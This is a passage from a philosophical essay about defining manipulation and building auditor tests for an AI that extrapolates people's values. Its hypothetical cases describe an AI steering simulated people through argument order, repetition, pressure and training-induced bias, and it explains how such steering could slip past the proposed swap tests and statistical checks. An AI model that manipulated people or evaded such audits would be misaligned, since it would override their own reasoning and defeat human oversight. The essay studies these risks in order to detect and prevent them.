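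Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's "efforts to adequately respond to their reasons for action" in order to make them fall short. They may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's rational capacities rather than bypass them, and need those capacities to work.

Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) defined manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to make a mistake". In the Mistake Account of his 2025 book, as the encyclopedia describes it, manipulation is influence that *operates* by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be either a faulty mental state, as in his 1996 account, or an *akratic* choice, in which someone acts against her own judgment of what is best. A parent who thinks a teenager should not have a new phone, but buys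 it anyway to end the nagging, makes an akratic choice. A parent who decides that ending the nagging is a good enough reason to buy the phone does not, even if the nagging was the same. The encyclopedia leaves open whether people will accept that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia.

### A case that divides them

Suppose an AI sincerely but wrongly believes that Ana's finances give her a strong reason to reject the view that future people count equally. While she reflects, it keeps showing her a picture of her savings shrinking as taxes rise to protect the distant future. The figures behind the picture are accurate, and the AI uses a picture only because pictures move Ana more than numbers do. She lets the thought of her savings count against the view and rejects it.

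On Hanna's definition, this is manipulation, because the AI deliberately used a nonrational means and Ana's deliberation got worse. It is also manipulation on Noggle's 2025 account, because the picture works by making her treat something irrelevant as relevant. Gorin would probably agree, because the AI chose its method only for its effect, even though it responds to what it takes to be her reasons. On Renzo's definition, it is not manipulation, because the AI wasn't trying to make her fall short of anything. It is also not manipulation on Barnhill's definition if lower taxes are in Ana's interest, because her error then serves that interest.

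Barnhill's verdict is a problem for extrapolation because it implies that an AI could make a million people a little more selfish, and so shift their views on future people, without manipulating any of them. Her condition may well describe how people use the word "manipulation", but it would be a bad safety rule. Under Renzo's requirement of intent, the zealots who passed the sincerity test would also not count as manipulators.

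Hanna's and Noggle's definitions are better suited to extrapolation because they depend on what happens to Ana. But the auditors can apply them only if they know that her savings are irrelevant. Most people would agree that someone's tax bill doesn't affect whether other people's pain counts. They would disagree more about whether the cost to Ana limits what she *owes* them, and a simulated person is unlikely to keep the two questions separate for long.

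Gorin's account suggests a test of the AI itself. He observes that an honest persuader will typically stop when she realizes her argument is unsound, even if the listener accepts it. The auditors could tell the AI, halfway through, that a statistic in its most effective argument is wrong. An AI that cares only about winning Ana's agreement would have no reason to withdraw the argument unless she was likely to find out. The test is operational as long as the error is one of plain fact. However, sincere zealots would pass it, since they can be as scrupulous about statistics as anyone else.

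The encyclopedia also notes that accounts like Renzo's are hard to evaluate until someone chooses which kind of reason an influence has to track. It lists objective, subjective, strategic, procedural, moral and prudential notions of reason, among others. Fred, for example, has a subjective reason to ask for box A, where he guesses the diamond is, and an objective reason to ask for box B. The AI can remove this conflict by opening the boxes, but it has no comparable way to resolve disagreement about what counts as a moral reason.

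### Which mistakes the auditors can check

"Mistake" can mean anything from an arithmetic error to a wasted life. The norms below are in rough order, starting with those that auditors can check without taking sides and ending with those that they can't.

| Norm | A way to break it | What the auditors need |
|---|---|---|
| logical consistency | believing that all pain counts equally and that pain after the year 2400 counts for less | a record of her beliefs, and agreement about what she means by them |
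| probabilistic coherence | drawing a conclusion that her own figures rule out | her figures, recorded before the influence |
| truth about settled facts | believing that the earth is flat | evidence that informed people accept |
| relevance | buying a house because it smells of cookies | a view about what bears on the decision |
| fitting emotion | feeling guiltier than her conduct warrants | a view about how bad her conduct was |
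| correct desire | wanting what is not worth having | a view about what is worth having |

The house example is one of a pair in Barnhill's draft. A seller who bakes cookies before showing a house manipulates the buyers, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window does not manipulate passers-by. The methods are nearly the same, but a good smell is an acceptable reason to buy cookies and a poor reason to buy a house. In these cases everyone knows what is relevant to each purchase, so the check would cause no trouble in practice.

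Several norms have a form that is easy to apply and one that is hard. Whether a desire is worth having is contested, but the auditors can identify an akratic choice by asking the person for her own judgment and checking whether the choice conflicts with it. If Ana says she accepts the view after her friend's year of nagging, the auditors can ask a copy of her, in private, what she really thinks. If she thinks the question is still open, the nagging has changed only what she says. If she has come to believe what she kept saying, she is no longer akratic, and the auditors have to ask whether the belief itself is a mistake.

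### The easy end: Bayes' rule

Suppose Ana wants to know whether a store of nuclear waste will leak within 400 years. Before the AI tells her anything, the auditors record her beliefs. She thinks that 10% of such stores will leak. She also thinks that a certain inspection raises an alarm at 80% of the stores that will leak and at 20% of those that won't. The AI then tells her that the inspection has raised an alarm at this store.

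By her own figures, 100 stores would produce 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so the chance of a leak is 8 in 26, or about 31%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

P(leak | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

But the AI delivers the news with photographs of a poisoned river, and Ana puts the chance at 80%. She has made a real mistake, and the auditors can establish this without knowing anything about nuclear waste. It is a mistake even if the AI sincerely believes that 80% is right, and even if the store later leaks. To find out whether the photographs caused the mistake, the auditors tell a second copy of Ana about the alarm without showing her the photographs. If she also says 80%, the photographs made no difference, and the mistake comes from how she handles alarms, which is a fairly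 common error.

The rule also applies to order. Suppose a second inspection, as reliable as the first, gives the all-clear. The alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 4 and the all-clear divides them by 4, so Ana should end where she began, at 1 to 9, or 10%. If she gives the second report half the weight of the first, as she does with arguments, it changes the odds only by a factor of 2. An alarm followed by an all-clear then leaves her at 2 to 9, or about 18%, while the reverse order leaves her at 1 to 18, or about 5%.

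The arguments about future people come with no error rates, so nobody can calculate where Ana should have ended up. A weaker check is still possible. A person who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion from the same information in any order, unless the order is itself informative. So if one Ana ends at +1.125 and another at −1.125 after hearing the same four arguments in different orders, at least one of them has made a mistake. The auditors can know this without judging how strong the arguments are, but they can't tell which Ana is mistaken. The check also assumes that arguments work like evidence. Sometimes an argument raises a possibility Ana had never thought of, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how likely she should then consider it.

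### The hard end: how much guilt is fitting

Barnhill describes two cases in which Mike makes his daughter Janice feel guilty. In the first, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, and Mike keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, though his real objection is the cost. She cancels the trip. In the second, she has embezzled money from her employer, and he keeps telling her that she did wrong and should return it, which she does. Barnhill counts only the first case as manipulation, because Janice's guilt about the trip is excessive, while her guilt about the money is appropriate.

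The company's accounts will show whether Janice took the money, and if she didn't, she has nothing to feel guilty about. It is harder to check whether someone feels the right amount of guilt. Suppose Ana flies abroad several times a year, and the AI shows her a film, accurate as far as anyone knows, about what a warmer climate may do to people centuries from now. Her guilt about flying rises from 2 to 7 on a scale of 10.

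| Fitting level, according to | Distance before | Distance after | Verdict on the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| first auditor: 8 | 6 | 1 | brought her closer |
| second auditor: 3 | 1 | 4 | led her astray |

The auditors have the same records and agree on every number except the first. Anyone who sets the fitting level above 4.5 will approve of the film, and anyone who sets it lower will reject it. The right level depends largely on how much people centuries from now matter, which is the question Ana is trying to answer.

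People have this disagreement about real films. The critic Richard Brody called Lars von Trier's handling of his themes "cheaply manipulative", whereas Barnhill finds his films sad and disturbing but not manipulative. She thinks such disputes are about whether viewers feel sadder than they should, which more facts about the films would not settle.

The edit to Fred has the same problem. If he hates Steve more than Steve deserves, lowering the hatred removes a mistake. If Steve deserves all of Fred's hatred, the edit introduces a mistake, even if Fred is later grateful for it. The auditors can look up what Steve has done, but they also need to know how much hatred it deserves, if any.

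### Definitions with the verdict built in

Few philosophers go further and define manipulation as wrongful influence, or as wrongful influence other than coercion. Allen Wood argued in 2014 that words such as "manipulation" and "coercion" are more useful when they refer to "objective facts about a situation" that give people reasons to condemn or approve of something. His example of a word defined by wrongness is "murder" in the sense of wrongful homicide. If a killing counts as murder only when it is wrong, calling it murder can't show that it was wrong. If manipulation were defined the same way, an AI with a rule against manipulating Ana would have to decide which influences were wrong before it could apply the rule, so the rule couldn't help it decide.

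Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, contrasts Wood with Marcia Baron, who thinks a good account has to explain why people disapprove of manipulation. The two demands are compatible because, as the encyclopedia points out, an account can explain the disapproval by linking manipulation to another undesirable feature, such as deception, without making it wrong by definition. Accounts based on mistakes do this. Someone can make a mistake without being wronged, so Wood's argument does not count directly against these accounts.

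It counts against part of the resulting test. Guilt is fitting only if one has done something wrong, so an auditor can't decide how guilty Ana should feel about flying without deciding how wrong it is to fly. That part of the test therefore depends on a moral verdict as much as the rule against wrongful influence does.

### The circularity argument

This suggests a general argument against using a real-mistake test in extrapolation:

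1. The AI extrapolates Ana in order to find out what she should value.
2. During the extrapolation, it has to reject influences that induce mistakes, including mistaken values and emotions.
3. It can recognize these influences only if it already knows which values and emotions are mistaken.
4. Which values and emotions are mistaken is part of what she should value.
5. So the AI has to supply part of the answer before it starts looking for it.

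Yudkowsky might object to the first premise. CEV depends on what Ana *would* want under certain conditions, and he hoped that this could be a question of simple fact. The AI could then predict the answer without judging her values. But if the AI must keep mistakes out of her reflection, it has to judge her values when it sets the conditions, and what Ana would want depends on that judgment. There is no simple fact to predict until somebody has decided which influences to remove.

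The second premise is true if the AI applies one of these definitions in full. It could instead apply only the part about checkable mistakes, and either leave the rest to another test or not test it at all.

The third premise is too strong. If two columns should match but don't, an accountant knows there is an error without knowing the correct sum. The check on order works the same way, and there is a version of it for emotions. If Ana's guilt is 7 when she watches the film and 3 when she reads the same facts in a table, at least one level seems wrong, though a defender of the film could reply that it taught her something more by helping her imagine what the table only listed. However, such comparisons reveal only mistakes that vary with how the facts are presented. If the AI raises Ana's guilt to 7 for every presentation, the auditors will find no mismatch, even if 7 is wrong.

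How far the fourth premise holds depends on the influence. Suppose the AI tells Ana that only sophisticated people count the future equally, and she agrees out of vanity. The auditors can object with almost no circularity, because they only have to hold that wanting to seem sophisticated is a bad reason for a moral view, which people on both sides can accept. Their verdict on the film is much more circular, because they cannot decide how much guilt is fitting without assuming something about future people.

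So the conclusion holds for some influences, and for those it matters how much of the answer the AI has to supply. The auditors can test this by running the extrapolation twice, with the fitting level at 3 and then at 8. If Ana reaches the same view of future people both times, the choice of level did not decide the result. If her views differ, the AI has to report both, since choosing one would amount to answering for her.

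### Formal norms alone

The simplest solution is to test only for errors in logic and probability. The AI would need no opinion about guilt, and auditors with opposite moral views would agree on the results. Everyone has some inconsistencies already, so the auditors would have to ask whether an influence *added* to Ana's.

A test like this catches the photographs of the river and the order of the arguments, but it misses an AI that changes Ana's starting estimate before she reasons. If she had thought from the beginning that half of all such stores would leak, the alarm would have taken her to 80% without any mistake. So the AI can first raise her starting estimate, perhaps by telling her at length about three stores that leaked, and then let her reason perfectly. The auditors would catch this only if they compared the new starting estimate with her earlier one and asked whether three stories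 justified the change. If the AI changed her values instead, there may be no earlier figure to compare.

Consistency doesn't protect Ana's values either. Gorin describes a woman who wants to avoid hurting her friend and wants to be someone who wants that. Subliminal messages then make her want to slap the friend and to be the kind of person who does. Gorin uses the example to make a point about autonomy, but it applies equally well here because her desires are as consistent after the change as they were before.

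Even when the AI honestly corrects a mistake, it can influence how the person fixes it. Suppose Ana believes that suffering counts equally whenever it happens, that one must always prevent the greater suffering, and that she may put her daughter's small troubles ahead of great suffering four centuries away. These beliefs conflict, and the AI is right to tell her so. She can restore consistency by giving up any one of them, and all three repairs satisfy the test. She will probably keep the third belief if the AI points out the conflict while she is comforting her daughter, but she may give it up if the AI does so while she is looking at a picture of a flooded city.

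### Ana's own standards

The AI could instead hold Ana to the standards of reasoning she already accepts. Before the run, the auditors ask her what ought to change her mind. She may answer that evidence and sympathy should, and that a speaker's voice or the order of the arguments should not. An influence fails the test if it changes her view in a way she has ruled out. Barnhill's draft mentions a related idea from Thomas Hill, that manipulation makes people decide in ways that rational people would not want to decide. Replacing "rational people" with "Ana" avoids having to say who is rational.

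This test handles the original example well. If Ana regards her habit of favouring early arguments as a bias, the order that led to +1.125 fails by her own standard. But people have not worked out their standards in much detail. If asked how guilty a film should make her feel, Ana will probably answer "as guilty as I ought to", which does not help the two auditors. Some people's standards are also bad. If a simulated person thinks she should believe whatever her pastor tells her, then by this test she makes no mistake when the AI speaks to her through a model of the pastor.

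The auditors also face a difficulty over whether to let Ana's standards change. If they fix the standards at the start, she cannot learn to reason better, which is part of what CEV requires. If they let the standards change, the AI can change them first and then persuade her. Whether it would help for her to *approve* of each change is a question for accounts based on approval.

### Modest standards that improve

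The last reply is to accept that the AI has to start with some standards and to make them as weak as possible. At first, the AI might enforce only consistency, coherence and settled facts. Ana reflects under those standards, proposes better ones, and reflects again under the new ones. This resembles Yudkowsky's way of defining wisdom in stages. The circularity need not be vicious, because people also improve their thinking this way, and nobody begins with a complete theory of good reasoning.

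The standards determine which material Ana sees, which can keep her from revising them. Suppose the first stage also contains a provisional level for fitting guilt. If the level is 3, the test rejects the film, so Ana never sees the material most likely to make her raise it. If the level is 8, she watches the film, feels guilt of 7, and has little reason to lower the level. Leaving out the level avoids this problem, but then the film passes automatically because it is accurate, and it may influence every standard she adopts later.

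Auditors can test whether the starting point matters by trying several. Suppose both Anas also hear other arguments about guilt, and after each round they move their standard halfway towards 6. The one who began at 3 goes to 4.5 and then 5.25, and the one who began at 8 goes to 7 and then 6.5. After two rounds both would approve of the film, so the disagreement between the two auditors no longer affects the result. After four rounds their standards are about 5.8 and 6.1. If the two Anas had stayed near 3 and 8, any verdict the AI gave on the film would have depended on which starting point it chose.

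The value of the convergence depends on the arguments that produced it. If the AI chose those arguments, its choice may have determined the 6, so the auditors would have to repeat the exercise with arguments collected from people who disagree about guilt.

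## Pressure, carelessness and the influencer's aims

A friend tells Ana every day for a year that decent people care about the distant future. The friend hides nothing and may believe what she says, but Ana may give in only because she is tired of arguing. Some philosophers would call the friend manipulative because of the pressure she puts on Ana. Others would decide based on what the friend wanted and whether she cared if Ana had a good reason to agree.

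### Pressure short of coercion

Pressure accounts place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early version from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because he wants to get on with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been "awkward and difficult".

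Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) add that a manipulator must have stopped trying to convince the target in good faith and instead try to "engineer the needed assent" by playing on whichever of her motives he thinks he can exploit. They count pressure as coercion when the incentives are too strong to reasonably expect a rational person to resist. Noggle traces manipulative pressure to a mistake by the target, but neither version requires deciding whether she was wrong to give in.

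In the doctor's case, someone attaches a penalty to refusing. Auditors can look for such penalties by rerunning the simulation without them. Suppose Ana's friend stops inviting her to dinner whenever she doubts the view, and Ana eventually accepts it. In the rerun, the friend makes the same arguments but invites her whatever she thinks. If Ana now rejects the view, she originally accepted it because of the lost invitations. The auditors can establish this without having any opinion about future people.

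This test misses a lot of manipulation. Putting the favourable arguments first puts no pressure on Ana, so all 24 orders pass. The encyclopedia points out that most of the philosophers hold only that pressure is one way to manipulate, so this is not an objection to them.

The AI can't simply leave social costs out of the simulation, because CEV has people grow up together, and people who never minded what their friends thought would be strange to grow up with. Some pressure also arises without anyone planning it. In an example from Klenk, Taylor moves into a hard-drinking fraternity because he can't afford to live elsewhere in the city. He hates alcohol but drinks with the others so that they will let him stay. Ana could meet the same kind of pressure in any close community, and the AI chose hers. The auditors could test for this by moving a copy of her to a town where most people hold the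 opposite view. If she agrees with her neighbours in both towns, the AI determined her view by choosing where she lived.

### Repetition, isolation and fatigue

A simulation also allows kinds of pressure that no doctor or friend could keep up. The AI could have Ana hear one argument for what feels to her like centuries, restrict who she spends time with, or keep her thinking long after she wanted to rest. Simple rules can limit each of these, though they leave some gaps.

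| Pressure | A simple limit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| repetition | every argument comes up equally often | what counts as the same argument |
| isolation | a minimum of company, and freedom to leave any group | whom she meets |
| fatigue | regular rest, and no conclusion counts until she confirms it when rested | how much effort hard thinking needs |

Repetition can change Ana's mind even if she learns nothing from it. Suppose a version of Ana no longer favours early arguments and gives all four arguments a weight of 1, so her total is 0. An argument loses 2% of its weight in every year that nobody mentions it, and the AI has someone repeat one of the favourable arguments every year. After 50 years, the other three weigh about 0.36 each, and her total is 1 + 0.36 − 0.36 − 0.36 = +0.64. After 200 years, it is +0.98.

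If every argument came up once a year, Ana's total would stay at 0. The auditors can count mentions, but they may disagree about whether a neighbour has repeated the argument about future pain if he retells it as a story about a flood. Limiting the time Ana spends on each side is cruder but easier to check.

Fatigue is the easiest to control. Michael Cholbi, whom the encyclopedia cites, suggests that manipulators may wear down people's resistance until those people form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. The AI can let Ana rest for a week and ask her again, which takes almost no effort. Isolation is harder to control. A rule that Ana must have ten hours of company a week is easy to check, but the AI could satisfy it by having her spend all ten hours with the friend who nags her.

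### Manipulativeness as a vice

Nagging and showing someone a misleading photograph are very different methods, so perhaps the connection lies in the people who use them. Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003) applies Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes. At one extreme, manipulative people steer others too much, or in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends, or they steer the wrong people. People with the opposite vice steer others too little. For example, they withhold advice that might have helped, or let a drunk guest drive home.

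According to the encyclopedia, this may not be enough to identify manipulation, since coercion is also an excess. Pressing sound arguments on someone who has the right to decide for herself and has said she doesn't want to hear them is an excess too, but few people would call it manipulation. For extrapolation, the label matters less than the conduct. A good rule should forbid an AI from making Ana listen to sound arguments for three centuries against her wishes.

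In a 2014 essay, Baron describes the manipulator's state of mind as "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He need not want her to make a mistake or be aware of his own aim. In an example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. The presents are plausibly an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this.

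An AI can pass the sincerity test and still be reckless. It might be sure that future people count equally, and think that the order "for, against, against, for" gives Ana's attention the right balance. But if it would have used any other order that won her agreement, it was reckless about the means, even though the order it chose happened to meet its own standard.

### Indifference to reasons

Open pressure makes it hard to distinguish manipulation from coercion. Klenk argues in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022) that if the target goes along with an open influence willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence avoid this problem by excluding open pressure. Klenk instead defines manipulation as *careless* influence, in which the manipulator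 does not care whether his method shows the target any reason to do, think or feel what he wants.

Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) explains how this applies even to someone as careful as Iago, who plans everything except whether Othello has good grounds for what he comes to believe. Othello's reasons matter to Iago only because they make Othello behave as Iago wishes.

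*Interpersonal Manipulation* contains Klenk's most exact version. An influencer avoids manipulation only if he meets two conditions:

1. If his method had not revealed reasons to the target, he would have chosen a different one.
2. The method he chooses does reveal reasons to her.

A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to do what her reasons support *because* she recognizes those reasons. Klenk allows that pictures and displays of emotion can do this, so the AI may still ask Ana to imagine life in four centuries. The influencer also doesn't have to care about the target's welfare. A marketer can put up a poster about a medicine's real benefits without caring what happens to the people who read it.

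The second condition seems too strict for a definition, because a devoted teacher whose diagram confuses the class fails it, and nobody would call her a manipulator. It is still the more useful condition for extrapolation, since it concerns what reaches Ana and not only what the AI cared about.

But to apply either condition, the auditors need to know which methods reveal reasons. Each of Ana's four arguments plausibly does, but whether their *order* does is disputed. Klenk suggests that his conditions suit causal models of how an influencer's choice depends on whether a method reveals reasons. Such a model could show that an AI would have chosen differently, but someone would first have to label which methods reveal reasons.

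### The aims test

The auditors can avoid the labels by using a simpler test. Under this *aims test*, an influence fails if the AI selected it because of the conclusion it produces.

1. The AI lists the influences it could use and records the conclusion it predicts from each.
2. The auditors save the AI's state just before it chooses, and then let it choose.
3. They restart it from the saved state with the predicted conclusions swapped, so that every order it expected to end in acceptance now seems to end in rejection, and the reverse. They change nothing else.
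4. If the AI now chooses differently, the predicted conclusion influenced its choice, and the influence fails.

The auditors need only the AI's predictions and permission to rerun its choice. Unlike in the sincerity test, they don't need to know which weights or feelings the AI considers correct. If the AI uses random numbers, they also keep those the same when they rerun the choice.

| How the AI picks the order | Its choice after the swap | Result | What Ana concludes |
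|---|---|---|---|
| whatever wins her agreement most firmly | the opposing arguments first | fails | accepts |
| alphabetically, which happens to put the favourable arguments first | the same order | passes | accepts |
| by a random draw | the same order | passes | accepts in half of all draws |

As with the sincerity test, a pass for the alphabetical AI doesn't show that +1.125 is Ana's own view, because she would have reached −1.125 if the arguments' titles had begun with different letters.

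Drawing the order at random removes the steering, because neither the AI nor anyone else picks the order for its result. Over many draws, neither side has an advantage. But half of the orders still lead Ana to reject the view, so an AI that makes one draw and reports "Ana accepts" is reporting a result that depended on chance. It should instead report that half of the orders lead her to accept the view and half lead her to reject it.

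The AI could discard the first random draw and draw again, so the auditors should supply the random number before the run. They should also apply the test to the AI's earlier choices, such as which arguments to include. If the AI picks three arguments for the view and one against, then shuffles them fairly, Ana still accepts the view in three quarters of the draws, because she rejects it only when the opposing argument comes first.

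The test can also miss steering that doesn't rely on the AI's predictions about Ana's conclusion. Suppose the developers told the AI to keep simulated people comfortable, so it picks whichever order leaves Ana calmest. If accepting the view calms her, the AI will lead her to accept it without using those predictions. The auditors could also swap its predictions about her mood, but they would first have to suspect that her mood was involved.

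### What intention means for an AI

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have the intentions that many accounts of manipulation require. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that lead more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It could well end up with designs that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One might say that manipulation requires no intention, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it does something merely similar to manipulation. One might also blame the designers for carelessness. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on *non-accidental* influence, which can include influence by recommender systems and generative AI.

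Klenk separates the question of whether someone has been manipulated from what the influencer is like. He argues that the fault in Othello's belief would be the same if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. Othello could complain about how he came to believe that Desdemona was unfaithful even if she really had been. This suits extrapolation, where the state of Ana's conclusion matters more than the AI's guilt. Klenk's own explanation, that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, is harder to use because the AI may be unable to do the simulated Ana an injustice if she is not a person.

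The aims test needs only a thin notion of intention, which doesn't require the AI to be conscious or have a will. The AI aimed at a conclusion if it would have chosen differently had it predicted a different conclusion.

Even so, the selection may have happened during training, long before the run. Suppose the developers rewarded the AI whenever simulated people ended up agreeing with one another. Training would then favour ways of presenting arguments that produce agreement. The finished AI might open with the same side every time without predicting anything, and it would pass the swap. To detect this, the auditors would have to look at what the developers rewarded. They could also train a second AI with a different reward and compare the two, though that might be very expensive.

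The AI's own account of its aims is weaker evidence. Joan would sincerely deny trying to make anyone feel guilty. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, observes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. He fears that an AI with a goal of its own would do the same. It could gradually shift people's norms towards its goal while describing this to itself as helpful advice.

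Auditors who can't inspect the AI's internal workings can still check its results. Suppose they know which answers the AI prefers, and the order of arguments always decides the answer, as it does for Ana. If the AI picks orders at random, the chance that ten unrelated questions all end in its preferred answer is 1 in 1,024. An AI that steers only one question in ten is much harder to catch. Over 100 questions, its preferred answer comes out about 55 times instead of 50, which could easily be luck. Over 1,000 questions, it comes out about 550 times instead of 500, which is roughly three standard deviations above chance and would justify an investigation.

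But a teacher whose pupils nearly always end up agreeing with her about arithmetic is not manipulating them.

### Explaining without aiming at a verdict

The aims test can count teaching as manipulation. Suppose the AI opens both boxes for Fred because it predicts that he will then ask for box B, where the diamond is. If the auditors swap its predictions so that it expects opening the boxes to make him ask for box A, it will try something else. It therefore fails the test, even though it has only shown Fred where the diamond is.

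Byrnes makes a general objection of this kind. He considers an AI that provides relevant information but has no preference about what people end up wanting, and grants that this fits ordinary ideas about manipulation rather well. He rejects the idea because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover difficult truths and explain them to people. He argues that nobody explains a new and counterintuitive idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying until the confusion clears. The explainer is therefore selecting influences by their effect on the listener's beliefs, and what people believe affects what they want.

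Byrnes is discussing conversations with real people, but the objection applies at least as strongly to extrapolation. Fred the hunter-gatherer would have to learn whole disciplines before he could form a view about the code of a safe AI. A tutor who did not care what Fred ended up believing would probably leave him as confused as before.

One reply is that the AI may aim at understanding but not at a verdict. Ana can understand an argument and still reject it. To check her understanding, the auditors can ask someone who finds the argument convincing whether her summary of it is fair. They can then ask her what the argument would imply in a new case. The AI may try any number of explanations to improve her score, as long as it makes the same effort for all four arguments and her final view plays no part in which explanation it chooses. The auditors can test whether her final view plays a part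 by swapping the predicted verdicts and leaving the predicted scores unchanged. The AI should then choose the same explanation as before.

This answers much of the objection, because it permits the persistence that Byrnes wants. It also addresses his worry that the better an AI can model people, the less sense it makes to ask whether it is manipulating them, since their choices follow from circumstances it can predict and change. The AI can predict what Ana will conclude, as long as it would have made the same choice if the prediction had been different.

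Aiming for someone to understand a question sometimes means aiming for a particular verdict. Anyone who fully understands a proof accepts the theorem, so a tutor who aims for understanding also aims for acceptance. This does little harm in mathematics, or in the case of Fred's diamond, because anyone can check the answer. The AI could be allowed to aim at the truth on such questions.

Moral arguments are more difficult. An AI convinced that pain in four centuries counts as much as pain today may think that Ana, who disagrees, can't really have imagined that future pain. It may then keep explaining until she agrees, sincerely believing that it is only improving her understanding. An independent examiner could stop this by confirming that Ana already understands, but not if the examiner shares the AI's conviction and also treats her disagreement as a failure to understand.

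Even with a fair examiner, choosing the explanation a person understands best can decide what she concludes. Suppose Ana scores 90 out of 100 on a comprehension test when she hears the favourable arguments first and 88 when she hears the opposing ones first. The AI honestly picks the order with the higher score, and her total is +1.125 instead of −1.125. It did not steer her, but a difference of two marks decided her view of the distant future. It would be more sensible to accept every order that brings her above some fixed score, perhaps 80, run as many of them as possible, and report how many lead her to each conclusion.

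### How much to steer

An AI could avoid most of these difficulties by doing very little. It could leave Fred alone in a library and never repeat an argument or correct a mistake. Fred would then learn almost nothing, and his extrapolated volition would be little better than his first guess. Baron's account is valuable here because she treats doing too little as a vice as well.

So the AI has to judge how much help to give. Suppose Ana wants to stop after hearing two arguments, both in favour of the view. It seems right to mention that there are others. If she says she has heard enough, a good friend might drop the subject or gently press her, depending on how much she has thought about it and why she wants to stop. If her mother had just died and the next argument was about duties to people close by, the friend might wait six months before raising it.

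The mean that Baron describes depends on the person, the moment, the manner and the purpose. If programmers required the AI to mention each unheard argument three times, at least a month apart, and then stop, the auditors could easily check that it did, but the rule would settle only the number and spacing of the reminders. Three reminders may be too many for Ana while she is grieving, whereas Fred may need several hundred corrections to learn algebra. The programmers could add exceptions for grief and for beginners, but someone would then have to decide when Ana's grief had eased enough or when Fred was no longer a beginner, and the next person might need an exception that nobody had written.

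More evidence does not remove the disagreement either. Two auditors can read the same log, in which the AI reminded Ana five times in a year, and one sees nagging while the other sees conscientious teaching. They disagree about how much encouragement someone like Ana should get, even though they agree about what the AI did and would agree about what it did in every rerun.

Patricia Greenspan's view of manipulation may reduce the number of such disputes. According to the encyclopedia, she holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary between relationships. The real Ana could agree in advance to treat the AI as her model's tutor, and approve a list of what a tutor may do. That would settle whether the AI may set her exercises or contact her friends. But no tutor's contract specifies how long to let a student struggle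 before giving her a hint, and the AI would have to decide that thousands of times in fifty years of simulated reflection.

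## Comparing with what the person would have concluded or approved

An AI that has to decide thousands of times whether to give Ana a hint needs a standard for those decisions. If it knew what she would have concluded without its help, it could treat any departure from that conclusion as manipulation, without anyone having to say how people ought to reason. It could also ask which influences she approves of, and leave the judgment to her.

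### If the AI had done nothing

In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to write a formula for manipulation. He wanted it for a *corrigible* AI, one that leaves people able to correct it or switch it off. The formula compares the values a person will probably have under the AI's policy, π, with those they would probably have under a policy of doing nothing, π₀:

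manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀)) − 1

P(V|π) is the probability distribution over the values, V, that the person may end up with given the policy π. The function "sim" measures how similar two distributions are, and ranges from 0 for distributions that don't overlap to 1 for identical ones. Empowerment is how much the policy adds to the person's power, which is roughly their ability to shape the world by acting on their values. Only a loss of power raises the score. Harms compares values as well as power because an AI that considered only people's power might brainwash them into having values that made them more powerful.

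Suppose Ana has a 30% chance of accepting the view that future people count equally if the AI does nothing, and a 60% chance after it has talked her through the history of ethics. If the auditors measure similarity by overlap, the similarity is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If she loses no power, the manipulation score is 1/0.7 − 1, or about 0.43. A hypnotic video that raised her chance to 60% without reducing her power would also score 0.43.

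Harms knows that his measure penalizes good counsel. He says it would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy, and he offers it only until someone finds a better one. A year later he advised discarding the whole formalism for a different reason. He had defined power as the difference between two expected values, and he found that an AI could score well by making the world terrible by most people's standards.

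Byrnes objects to comparing values because even plain, true information can change what a person wants. Harms replies that he means *terminal* values, the things someone wants for their own sake, rather than the plans that serve them. His AI may tell him that a shop is closed, even though he will then no longer want to go there, and it may tell Fred where the diamond is. But he wants protection from an AI that warps his terminal values by telling him one fact after another.

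This reply works for errands, but Ana's question is about what matters for its own sake, or something close to it. If she cares about pain wherever it occurs and has never pictured anyone suffering four centuries from now, the argument about future pain only changes how she applies a value she already has. If she cares only about people she could meet, the same argument changes the value itself. The auditors would have to know which description is right. In his essay on idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot with a slot in which its programmers have written its goal. He says that people have no such slot and that their beliefs, values and habits are tangled together.

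The purpose of extrapolating Ana is to find out how her terminal values would change. Even if the auditors could identify those values, a test that forbids the AI to change them would defeat that purpose.

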